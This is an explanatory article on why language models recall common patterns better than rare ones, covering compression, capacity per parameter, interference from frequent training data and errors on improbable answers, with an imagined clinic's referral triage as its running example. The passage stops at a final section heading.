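# Why language models favour common answers, and how to test them before trusting them with rare cases

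## What a language model keeps from its training text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its makers adjust a network of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program is good at predicting a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. The finished model contains the weights but not the collection. ChatGPT and its competitors run on language models, and organisations use them to sort letters, summarise files and suggest diagnoses.

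A language model's weights take up far less space than its training text, so they hold an incomplete record of it. Computer scientists call this lossy compression, which means storing data in less space by permanently discarding some detail. Patterns that appear throughout the text are preserved well, while a fact or type of case that appears only a handful of times may be lost entirely. Anyone considering using a model to make or support decisions in a field with little written material therefore needs to find out what is missing, starting with how training stores information in the weights.

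### Predicting one token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word: "cough" is probably one token, while a rare drug name may take four or five. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the candidate for the next place. Take the sentence "The patient has a cough", with invented probabilities that make the sums come out whole:

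| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 1/16 | 4 |
| The | patient | 1/256 | 8 |
| The patient | has | 1/8 | 3 |
| The patient has | a | 1/4 | 2 |
| The patient has a | cough | 1/32 | 5 |

The last column is the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The logarithm is base 2, so the loss is in bits. A token the model was certain of has a loss of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The loss for the whole sentence is 22 bits. If the sentence had ended in "goitre", with a probability of 1/4,096, the loss for the last token would have been 12 bits instead of 5. The loss does not depend on whether the sentence is true. Training means computing this loss on a batch of text, adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeating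 this over trillions of tokens.

A program generates text by choosing a token according to the model's probabilities, appending it and running the model again. The rule for choosing is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidates have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47, 33 and 19 per cent. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

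A model with only this training is called a base model, and it only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper does. Developers therefore add post-training, which is further training on instructions paired with good replies, on human judgements of which reply is better, or on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that has to run. Post-training changes which continuations the model favours but usually adds few new facts, so most of what a chatbot can recall about the world comes from the base model.

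### Prediction and compression are the same problem

The 22 bits in the example are also the length of a message. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that the length of a text's ideal code, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the text's probability, so likely texts get shorter codes than unlikely ones. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) how arithmetic coding gets within a bit or two of that ideal.

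The sender and receiver have the same model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. "The" has a slice 1/16 wide. The sender divides that slice among the possible second tokens, keeps the part for "patient", and continues in the same way. After five tokens, the remaining slice is about one four-millionth wide, and a binary fraction of 22 digits or slightly more is enough to identify a point inside it. The receiver makes the same divisions, finds which slice contains the number at each step, and recovers the sentence exactly. As plain text, at eight bits a character, the sentence takes 184 bits.

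A developer who lowers the loss therefore shortens the code, and vice versa. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, to compress the first gigabyte of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The code was 8.3 per cent of the original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for gzip, an ordinary file compressor.

Recovering the Wikipedia text exactly required both Chinchilla and 83 megabytes of code, which records, token by token, where the real text departed from the model's forecast. The experiment therefore does not show that Chinchilla contains Wikipedia. (When Delétang and colleagues counted the model's weights as part of the compressed file, it came out 140 times larger than the original.) A chatbot answers questions without any such code. It follows the model's probabilities, and nothing corrects it where the true text was improbable. Recall from the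 weights alone is therefore lossy, even though the same model can be used to compress text without loss.

### The blurry image, and where it misleads

Ted Chiang's *New Yorker* essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) popularised the idea that a language model keeps a lossy copy of its training text. It opens with a photocopier error from 2013, when workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the Xerox machine printed 14.13 in all three. To save space, the copier stored a single image for patches that looked alike and reused it. Because the copy was sharp, nobody could see from it that two of the numbers were wrong.

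Chiang then imagined compressing the whole web onto a server with one per cent of the space needed, by keeping statistical regularities and dropping the exact words. The server could answer questions with the gist of what it had stored, but would fill the gaps with plausible inventions. He considered chatbots' false statements the same kind of artefact as the wrong room sizes.

The JPEG comparison works well for facts but less well for wording. A JPEG program tries to restore one particular picture. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that a language model has no such target, because there are many equally good ways to write an encyclopaedia article and any of them will do. This objection applies less to a dose or a date, which has only one right answer.

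Rules are a bigger exception. Chiang himself noted that the best way to compress a million sums is to work out the principles of arithmetic and store a calculator, which can also solve sums that were never in the file. He doubted that models did this, because GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI had built ChatGPT, got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right. That evidence is now old, and researchers can observe models learning a rule in small experiments. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small models on half of all the division problems in modular arithmetic, which wraps round at a fixed prime number as the hours wrap round at twelve, and tested them on the other half. With the prime 113, each half contains 6,328 problems. The smallest models that got nearly everything right on both halves had slightly fewer parameters than the researchers estimated were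 needed to store the training answers one by one, so their weights held something more compact than a list of those answers.

A deployed system can also get information from outside the model's weights. It may search a set of documents and give the model what it finds (retrieval), or write and run a short program. Facts obtained this way avoid the loss that occurs in training, though the model still has to read them correctly.

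Chiang said he would drop the comparison if models produced output as good as their input, so that developers could train new models on it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) did something close to this in *Physics of Language Models*. They had Meta's LLaMA 2 write 40 versions of each biography in a set about invented people, and models trained on these versions stored nearly as much as models trained on text from sentence templates. But LLaMA 2 must have been given the facts, since the people were invented, so its good paraphrases don't show that it recalls its own training text well.

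The comparison still holds for arbitrary facts. Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that skills such as reasoning and following instructions can be compressed, and that developers keep fitting more of them into fewer parameters. A museum's founding year can't be worked out from other facts, so a model has it only if its weights store it. Even if the year is known to fall between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, so storing it takes about 9 bits. Across 100 models with public weights and release dates, Li found no detectable increase over time in the number of such facts a model of a given size could supply.

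### How much fits in the weights

To measure how many bits a model can hold, researchers train small models on invented facts whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and other attributes. The random choices behind one person come to 47.6 bits, excluding the name. After training, the researchers added up the loss on the tokens that carry names and facts, ignoring the filler between them. A lower loss means the weights must be supplying more bits. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter.

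Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation using meaningless text. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carried exactly 11 bits and could not be predicted from the others. They calculated the amount memorised by taking the strings' full information content and subtracting the number of bits needed to encode them using the trained model. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

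A model with a trillion parameters can hold 250 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter, or 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. Morris and colleagues cite a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At two or three bytes per token, the figure Delétang and colleagues give, that text comes to 30 to 45 terabytes. (Morris and colleagues put it at around 7 terabytes, which is less than half a byte per token and looks too low for plain text.) The weights of a trillion-parameter model could then hold between 0.6 and 1.5 per cent of the text, close to the one per cent that Chiang picked for his imaginary server. Even if the text compressed as well as Wikipedia did with Chinchilla, it would need 2.5 to 3.7 terabytes, still more than the weights could hold. The model that Morris and colleagues cite has only 8 billion parameters, enough for 2 to 3.6 gigabytes.

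The 250 and 450 gigabyte figures are rough because they extrapolate far beyond the models tested. A trillion parameters is 2,000 times the size of the largest model in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments and 50,000 times the size of the largest that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings. The result also depends on the set-up. Song and Ye adapted Morris and colleagues' method to their own small models and got only 0.785 bits per parameter.

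Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that the usual estimates are too low because earlier studies used short training and limited tuning. They showed their models every fact up to 40,000 times and looked for the smallest model that got all of them right. The network width required grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which would mean far more capacity than a fixed number of bits per parameter. However, the parameter count for that result excludes the table in which the model keeps one row for every name, and at 49,920 facts, their largest set, this table made up 99 per cent of all parameters. When they counted everything, they too arrived at about 2 bits per parameter (2.04 to 2.19) on the larger sets. The range of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter therefore seems usable only as an order of magnitude.

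Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that, at two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together. A trillion-parameter model has over 140 times as many, so lack of space alone can hardly explain why a very large model misses a fact that is on Wikipedia.

The 2-bit figure came from models trained on each fact 1,000 times. With 100 repetitions it fell to 1 bit, and when the researchers added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Rounding the weights to 4 binary digits each after training, which saves memory, reduced the 2 bits to 0.7. Real training text is full of junk and mentions many facts far fewer than 100 times, so what a model keeps depends heavily on how training handles rare material, which is learned later than frequent material.

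### When a decision counts as trusted

How much a gap in the weights matters depends on how people use the output. Someone trusts the model when they act on its output without redoing the work. A clerk who books whatever appointment the model proposes is trusting it, but a doctor who reads a letter and forms a view before looking at the model's suggestion is not. A colleague who skims the output before approving it is trusting the model not to make errors that a skim would miss. For example, someone who checked the Xerox floor plan only for legibility would have missed its errors.

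An imaginary clinic receives 10,000 referral letters a month from family doctors. A language model reads each letter and assigns it to a queue, which determines the patient's department and waiting time. A clerk books appointments from the queue without opening the letter. Of the letters, 9,500 concern common problems, such as worn knees, cataracts and persistent coughs. Another 400 are uncommon, and 100 are rare. Each rare letter concerns a condition that a doctor at the clinic might see once in several years, and about which there is little text for a model to train on. The clinic receives about five of these rare letters every working day.

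## Why training favours frequent patterns

Suppose a developer trained a model on letters in the same proportions as the clinic's post: 95 per cent common, 4 per cent uncommon and 1 per cent rare. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so each kind of letter counts in proportion to its share. Cutting the loss on common letters by 0.1 bits per token lowers the average by 0.095 bits. To lower the average as much through the rare letters, training would have to cut their loss by 9.5 bits per token, which is more than the entire loss on most tokens.

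Models learn some rare material, and large models learn a lot of it. But rare material has the least influence on the weights, and in a small model, frequent material can permanently prevent the model from learning it.

### How uneven text is

In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. The second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed the rule exactly, the 100 most common words would make up about 46 per cent of the text, and the rarest 25,000 only 6 per cent.

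Some names also appear far more often than others. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts mentions of countries in the training text of OLMo 2, a family of language models whose weights and training text are published by the Allen Institute for AI. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Across some 215 countries and territories, the most mentioned appears about 8,600 times as often as the least mentioned.

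Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, broke the training loss down by word. In two large collections of web text, the 2,500 most common words made up about three quarters of the text and nearly three quarters of their models' total loss. The average loss can therefore fall while the loss on rare words rises. Chung and Kim trained otherwise identical 85-million-parameter models with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. Going from the smallest vocabulary to the largest lowered the average loss from 4.59 to 4.52 bits per word, but raised the loss on the 20,000 rarest words from 16.1 to 19.3 bits. The largest-vocabulary models typically gave those words about a ninth of the probability that the smallest-vocabulary models did.

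Chung and Kim found no such trade-off when the model grew and the vocabulary stayed the same. In the Pythia series, a set of research models trained on the same text, the loss on common words fell steadily as the models grew from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the loss on rare words did not rise.

The rule for adjusting the weights also affects how much more slowly a model learns rare words than common ones. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) shows that Zipf's law holds for tokens as well as words. It also compares two of these rules on a small GPT-2 model. Plain gradient descent, which moves every weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, made little or no progress on rare tokens. Adam, which most developers use, scales the step for each weight separately, and it made progress on both common and rare tokens.

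### Which features a small model keeps

If a model had unlimited capacity, the small weight of rare material in the average would only delay learning it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains how frequent material can prevent a model with limited capacity from learning rare material, however long it trains.

The researchers begin with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. Its input is a list of 1,024 random numbers. Each task is to compute several quantities, and each quantity depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, which they call a feature. The network first reduces the 1,024 inputs to N numbers, where N is its width, and then computes the answers from those. If the tasks together need more than N features, the network has to leave some out.

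What stays depends on a feature's utility:

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature to that task

A feature's importance here means how much the error on the task falls once the network has the feature. The tasks in this set-up share no features, so the average loss is the sum of the utilities of the features the network lacks. That sum is smallest when the network keeps the N features with the highest utility.

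Take three tasks that make up 80, 19 and 1 per cent of the examples. Let the importance of each task's features fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which is 1/j² for the j-th feature. The utilities are then:

| Feature | Task with 80% of examples | Task with 19% | Task with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.8000 | 0.1900 | 0.0100 |
| 2nd | 0.2000 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| 3rd | 0.0889 | 0.0211 | 0.0011 |
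| 4th | 0.0500 | 0.0119 | 0.0006 |
| 5th | 0.0320 | 0.0076 | 0.0004 |
| 8th | 0.0125 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| 9th | 0.0099 | 0.0023 | 0.0001 |

Eight features of the most common task and four of the next have a utility above 0.0100. All twelve rank above the first feature of the rare task, so a network of width 12 learns nothing about the rare task. The network removes 93 per cent of the error on the most common task, 87 per cent on the next and none on the rare one. Its average error still falls by 91 per cent, so someone who looked only at the average would think the network had learned nearly everything.

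At width 13, the network learns the rare task's first feature, which alone removes 61 per cent of the error on that task. It learns the second only at width 27. Doubling the rare task's share of the data from 1 to 2 per cent would reduce the width needed for the first feature from 13 to 10.

A rare task is at a further disadvantage if it is complex, meaning it needs many features of similar importance, because each feature then has little utility. When Huang and colleagues varied both complexity and frequency, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did.

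Trained networks followed the predicted ranking closely. In the simplest version, with 32 tasks of one feature each, a network of width N appeared to learn only the N most frequent tasks, at the widths the researchers tried. Even when they extended a set of runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the networks still did about as badly on the tasks they hadn't learned as if they had given the average answer every time.

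### How frequent tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes the end result of training. But during training, every rare example moves the weights towards the rare task, so something must undo those moves.

Each training step uses the gradient to change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest on the current batch of examples. A batch of common examples therefore changes the weights to reduce the remaining error on common tasks. If the network has no spare capacity, this also changes the weights that had just begun to encode the rare task. Huang and colleagues call the result an update-and-forget loop, because the network learns a little from each rare example and loses it before the next one arrives.

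They work this out for a single neuron learning two unrelated tasks, one common and one rare. A rare example shifts the neuron slightly towards the rare task. Each common example that follows shrinks that shift by a fixed proportion, so after G common examples about e^(−2ηG) of it remains, where η is the size of a training step. With a step size of 0.01, 14 per cent remains after 100 common examples and less than 0.01 per cent after 500. With two neurons, each settles on a different task, so the network keeps both.

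The overwriting weakens as the network learns the common tasks. The gradient from those tasks is at most proportional to the square root of their remaining error, so cutting that error to a hundredth lowers the limit to a tenth. A wide network reduces the error enough for what it learns from rare examples to survive. A narrow network always has some common feature left to learn, so the overwriting continues. In the example above, the weakest feature in the network of width 12 has a utility of 0.0119. If the rare feature, with a utility of 0.0100, briefly replaces it, training on the common examples reverses the change. With room for a thirteenth feature, the rare feature stays, because the strongest common feature not yet learned has a utility of only 0.0099.

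To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch. This changed the gaps between rare examples but not their total number. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks kept most of what they learned and added to it. Longer gaps hurt performance at every width, but far less in wide networks.

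### Rare tasks in real language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added two invented tasks to this text. They chose 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear in a row, and a third token marks whether the first has the lower value. In the addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two, wrapping round at 100. They trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the other half, so a model could not do well just by remembering the sequences it had seen.

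The sequences appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. In the comparison runs, a batch held about 4.2 million tokens and a full run had about 50,000 batches. At the lowest rate, the task therefore appeared about 5,000 times among 210 billion tokens.

Larger models learned rarer tasks. With 10 to 100 comparisons per batch, size affected only how fast the models learned. Models of all sizes had about the same loss on comparisons by the time they reached the same loss on ordinary text. With one comparison per batch, the smaller models' loss on the task levelled off, one model after another, while the larger models' loss kept falling. Addition was harder, and only larger models trained on it at the higher frequencies progressed from memorising the training sequences to solving new ones.

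The researchers also found the interference in the weights. They measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the model with 20 million parameters, the alignment averaged 0.10 but varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept changing the relevant neurons at random. In the model with a billion parameters, it averaged almost exactly zero. Batches that contained comparisons had an alignment of about 0.08 in that model, which was enough for it to learn from because there was so little noise.

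These experiments support the explanation, but they are an unusually harsh test of rare material. Neither the simple network's tasks nor the invented token codes have anything in common with the rest of the training data. A letter about a rare disease is mostly made of ordinary words and ordinary medicine, which a model has learned from millions of other documents. Only the details that set the rare disease apart have to compete for room on their own. (Those are, unfortunately, the details that should decide which queue the letter goes to.)

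Huang and colleagues did not train models above 4 billion parameters or test models trained for much longer than usual. They also don't claim that interference is the only reason size helps, since larger networks can represent more and learn more from each example. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports that an MIT team has proposed another explanation, based on how models pack more concepts into their internal numbers than there are numbers.

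### Choosing the more familiar name

A model that has not yet learned a task may simply choose the answer that appears more often in its training text. Chan and colleagues studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is the larger country. Brazil is about 15 times as large, but the OLMo 2 training text mentions France three times as often. A model that picks the more frequent name will therefore answer France.

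They trained small models of 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of web text plus varying amounts of correctly completed comparisons. They saved a copy of each model every 200 training steps and asked it about every pair of countries, in both orders. They then fitted a statistical formula that predicted the model's choices from how often each country had appeared in the training text so far, which country came first in the question, and each country's actual size. If the predictions became much worse without one of these factors, the model was probably relying on it.

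At first the models chose the country they had seen more often. This tendency peaked around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. Next they chose by position, favouring whichever country came first or whichever came last. Some then began to compare areas, but others never did.

Whether the models learned to compare areas depended on the amount of task data. With no added comparisons, or with comparisons making up 0.01 per cent of the text (about 100,000 tokens), the models were still answering by position when training ended. With 0.1 per cent, they began to compare areas at around step 2,500. With 1 per cent, they did so within the first 1,000 steps and skipped the position stage. The early preference for familiar names was the same in all four cases.

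Chan and colleagues also checked whether the models were just memorising the added comparisons. They left a fifth of the country pairs out of the training examples, and a model did about as well on those as on the rest. This rules out memorising pair by pair, but it doesn't prove that the model had learned any country's area from the web text, since it could have worked out the order of the countries from the other comparisons.

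Evening out how often countries appeared did weaken the early preference. The researchers selected web documents so that every country had roughly the same number of mentions, and did the same for the added comparisons. When both were even, the preference for familiar names almost vanished, and the models learned to compare areas sooner and more reliably than in any other condition. They learned this least well when both were as uneven as ordinary text. For countries, most of the difference came from the web text, but for people's birth years the added comparisons mattered more, perhaps because web text rarely mentions most people.

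This is the best evidence that uneven frequencies cause the problem, because the researchers changed the frequencies directly. But they acknowledge that to even out the mentions they had to choose different documents, with fewer about American politics, for example, so the texts differed in subject as well as frequency.

The same stages appear in full-sized models trained on natural text alone. Chan and colleagues examined 26 saved copies of each of four OLMo 2 models. On the question of which country is larger, where guessing would score 50 per cent, the results at the end of the main training stage were:

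| Model size (parameters) | Text seen by the end (tokens) | Starts comparing areas after | Correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.0 trillion | never | 61% |
| 7 billion | 3.9 trillion | never | 65% |
| 13 billion | 5.0 trillion | about 1 trillion tokens | 74% |
| 32 billion | 5.0 trillion | about 400 billion tokens | 85% |

The smallest model scored 67 per cent after only 5 billion tokens, higher than its final score. This is probably because large countries tend to be mentioned more often, so choosing the familiar name is often right. An early score like this would fall sharply on a test made up of large countries that people seldom write about, even though it can look like partial knowledge of geography.

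Chan and colleagues found further evidence of this by asking the 32-billion-parameter model nine kinds of comparison question in both directions, such as which country is larger and which is smaller. Other comparisons covered people's birth years, films' box-office takings and universities' wealth. At the first saved copy of the model, familiarity was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where the familiar name is usually wrong.

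By the end of that stage, the same model chose the larger country in both orders for 78 per cent of pairs and was wrong in both for 9 per cent. For the remaining 13 per cent, its answer changed when the researchers swapped the two names. It did worse when asked which of two universities had more students. It was right in both orders for only 53 per cent of pairs, and for 37 per cent it chose whichever university came first.

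The preference for familiar names persists after the stage in which it dominates. In the small models trained on ordinary, uneven text, accuracy late in training was still higher when the correct country was the one mentioned more often, though the gap had narrowed. For the large models, Chan and colleagues could only observe the stages, because retraining a model with 32 billion parameters on altered text would have cost too much.

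### Larger models and more frequent examples

A larger model or a higher share of relevant text can bring rare material over the threshold for being learned. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how sharp that threshold can be by mixing invented biographies, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when the biographies made up 30 per cent of the text or less. At 40 per cent, it recalled about 80 per cent of them.

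Repetition alone did not get a model over the threshold. When biographies made up 20 per cent of its training text, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 repetitions, but they trained only on biographies. When a model must also learn from web text with the same weights, a fact's share of the training text matters as well as the number of times it appears. Gu and colleagues give a similar explanation to Huang and colleagues. They treat the model as having a fixed capacity, which training fills with whatever lowers the average loss most for the space it takes up.

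As a result, a model can learn more facts when its training data contains fewer of them. Gu and colleagues kept only 56 per cent of the biographies but held the total share of biography text constant, so each remaining biography appeared more often. Recall rose from nearly zero to 40 per cent of the full original set. When they kept 62.5 per cent, each biography was again too rare, and recall fell back to almost nothing.

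Larger models can learn facts that make up a smaller share of their training data. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, each tenfold increase in model size allowed a model to reliably learn facts about 14 times as rare. The exact ratio will differ for real text, where some facts are harder to learn than others. But leading commercial models are far larger than those in the experiments, and have probably learned many things that all the models described here would have missed.

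A developer who wants a model to know a particular rare subject can also add more text about it, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be more efficient than building a larger model. The added text can be very plain. Gu and colleagues took Wikipedia biographies and added short entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. The model learned 20 times as many facts when these entries equalled 30 per cent of the length of the original biographies, with no increase in the total share of biography text.

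The clinic is unlikely to have either option with a model it buys. It also won't know how often its rare conditions appeared in the training text, or how much other text competed with them, so it cannot calculate whether the model has learned to recognise them. It has to test the model on letters about those conditions instead.

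## Why the model gives the usual answer when the right one is unusual

A model may have learned to recognise a rare condition and still name a common one when given a letter about the rare one. This can happen because the general frequency of an answer outweighs the details in the letter when the model computes its probabilities. The decoding rule can also cause it by always choosing the common answer, even when that answer is only modestly more probable. Post-training may also have shifted the model towards typical answers before the clinic bought it. The clinic can change the decoding rule with one setting, but it can do much less about the other two causes.

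### How frequency outweighs the evidence

Suppose that, of the clinic's old letters about swollen knees, 1,000 concern a worn joint and 10 concern a rare tumour. A certain description of the pain appears in 90 per cent of the tumour letters and 10 per cent of the worn-joint letters, so it favours the tumour by 9 to 1. That makes 9 tumour letters and 100 worn-joint letters with the description. If a new letter contains it, the chance of a tumour is 9 in 109, or about 8 per cent.

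Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

9/100 = 1/100 × 9

In statistics, the prior is the odds of an answer before considering the evidence. If the usual diagnosis starts out 100 times as likely as a tumour, the evidence would have to favour the tumour by more than 100 to 1 to make it the likelier answer.

The 8 per cent in this example is correct, and a doctor with the same files should reach it too. But a model's prior comes largely from its training text, which may not match the patients at a particular clinic. A specialist centre might see one tumour for every ten worn joints. There the same description would give a 47 per cent chance of a tumour (9 in 19), while a model with a prior of 100 to 1 would still put it at 8 per cent.

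A model can also give the evidence too little weight. Say the letter includes a scan result that is 10,000 times as likely with the tumour as with a worn joint. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of the tumour, a probability of 99 per cent. A model trained on very few such letters may not have learned how decisive the result is. If it treats the result as only 9 times as likely with the tumour, the probability of the tumour is 8 per cent again. A model that has learned less about what a rare finding means therefore relies more on what is common.

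In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this reasoning to predict that language models would make mistakes even when the input allows only one correct answer. In theory the prior should make no difference in such cases, but a model's estimate of the evidence is imperfect, so it still gives several answers some probability and the prior affects which one it chooses. The researchers claim only that a model should behave as if it used Bayes' rule, not that it does so internally.

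### Ciphers with unlikely answers

One test used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The best-known version, rot-13, shifts by 13 places, and people on web forums use it to hide the answers to puzzles. Anyone who follows the rule can decode any text, whether or not the decoded text makes sense.

The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled the result to get word sequences that almost nobody would write. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences correctly but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example from counting. GPT-4 usually counted a list of 30 letters correctly and usually failed with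 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

| Task given to GPT-4 | Correct when the answer was probable | Correct when the answer was improbable |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Count the letters in a list | 97% (30 letters) | 17% (29 letters) |

McCoy and colleagues also changed a single word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but odd one and encoded the result. One sentence asked whether people were building a bridge of their "owl", and GPT-4 decoded the word as "own". It turned a plan to collaborate with "otters" into one to collaborate with "others", and a "beige responsibility" into a "big" one. Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the usual word more often than the correct one. These errors are hard to catch because the output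 reads better than the right answer would. (The same tendency is useful when the odd word really is a typing error, as the researchers point out.)

GPT-4 made much larger errors with rot-10, a cipher that was rare in its training data, than with rot-13. Its output differed from the correct sentence by 68.4 characters on average, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. The rot-10 output often had nothing to do with the message. In several cases it was a well-known saying, and in one it was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Bayes' rule predicts this for a model that can extract almost nothing from the input, because only the prior is left. Likewise, a model that has barely learned a rare disease may answer with whatever is most common in that type of letter, even if that is unrelated to the disease.

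Improbable inputs reduced accuracy less than improbable answers did. When the task was to encode sentences rather than decode them, so that the sentence was the input, GPT-4 got 21 per cent of the ordinary sentences right and 11 per cent of the improbable ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between the two. By analogy, a plainly worded letter about a rare tumour should worry the clinic more than a strangely worded letter about a worn knee.

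The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. With numbers, it scored 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending order, which are mentioned about equally often. An unusual instruction can therefore reduce accuracy even when the cases are ordinary.

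McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes, and they asked for answers without intermediate steps. They argue only that improbable answers are harder for a language model to produce, not that they are impossible.

### Reasoning step by step

If a model makes poor use of the evidence, having it work through the evidence in stages might help. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time and then write out the whole string. This made GPT-4 much more accurate, but it was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. With rot-13, it correctly decoded 70 per cent of common words such as "mariner" and 26 per cent of nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw".

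Because GPT-4 wrote down each letter, the researchers could check whether the final answer matched the steps. A model that has worked out S, T, A and Z should answer "STAZ", but it may write "STAY" because that is a word. For a shift of four places, with 100 strings of each kind, they found:

| Correct answer | Steps right | Of these, final answer wrong | Steps wrong | Of these, final answer right |
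|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 26 | 7 | 74 | 34 |
| Nonsense string | 21 | 14 | 79 | 1 |

When the answer was a common word, the pull towards familiar words helped more often than it hurt. It corrected 34 strings that GPT-4 had decoded wrongly and introduced errors into 7 that GPT-4 had decoded correctly. When the answer was nonsense, it corrected one string and introduced errors into 14, two thirds of those GPT-4 had decoded correctly. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 showed similar overall trends.

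The nonsense strings make this an extreme test, since even the rarest disease has a name that somebody has written down. But the result matters to anyone who plans to check a model by reading its reasoning, because a model can get the steps right and still give the wrong final answer. The reader has to compare the answer with the steps.

Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave a preview version some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher task still ranged from 92 per cent for the most probable answers to 47 per cent for the least probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

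The gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9 against 100 per cent). Scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. The gap between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical sorting returned when every word in the list began with "i". A gap also returned when they combined a rarer cipher with less probable sentences. A clinic that tests a model only on easy medical letters could miss a similar weakness.

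A brief search found no repeat of these tests on models released in 2025 or 2026. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages above describe only older models. Many current models can also decode a cipher by writing and running a short program instead of guessing, a remedy McCoy and colleagues suggested. That remedy doesn't extend to medical diagnosis, because no short program can turn a description of a swollen knee into the right diagnosis. The prior should still matter wherever a current model is unsure what the evidence means, but we can't estimate from GPT-4's cipher results how often that happens with a medical letter.

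### From probabilities to a single answer

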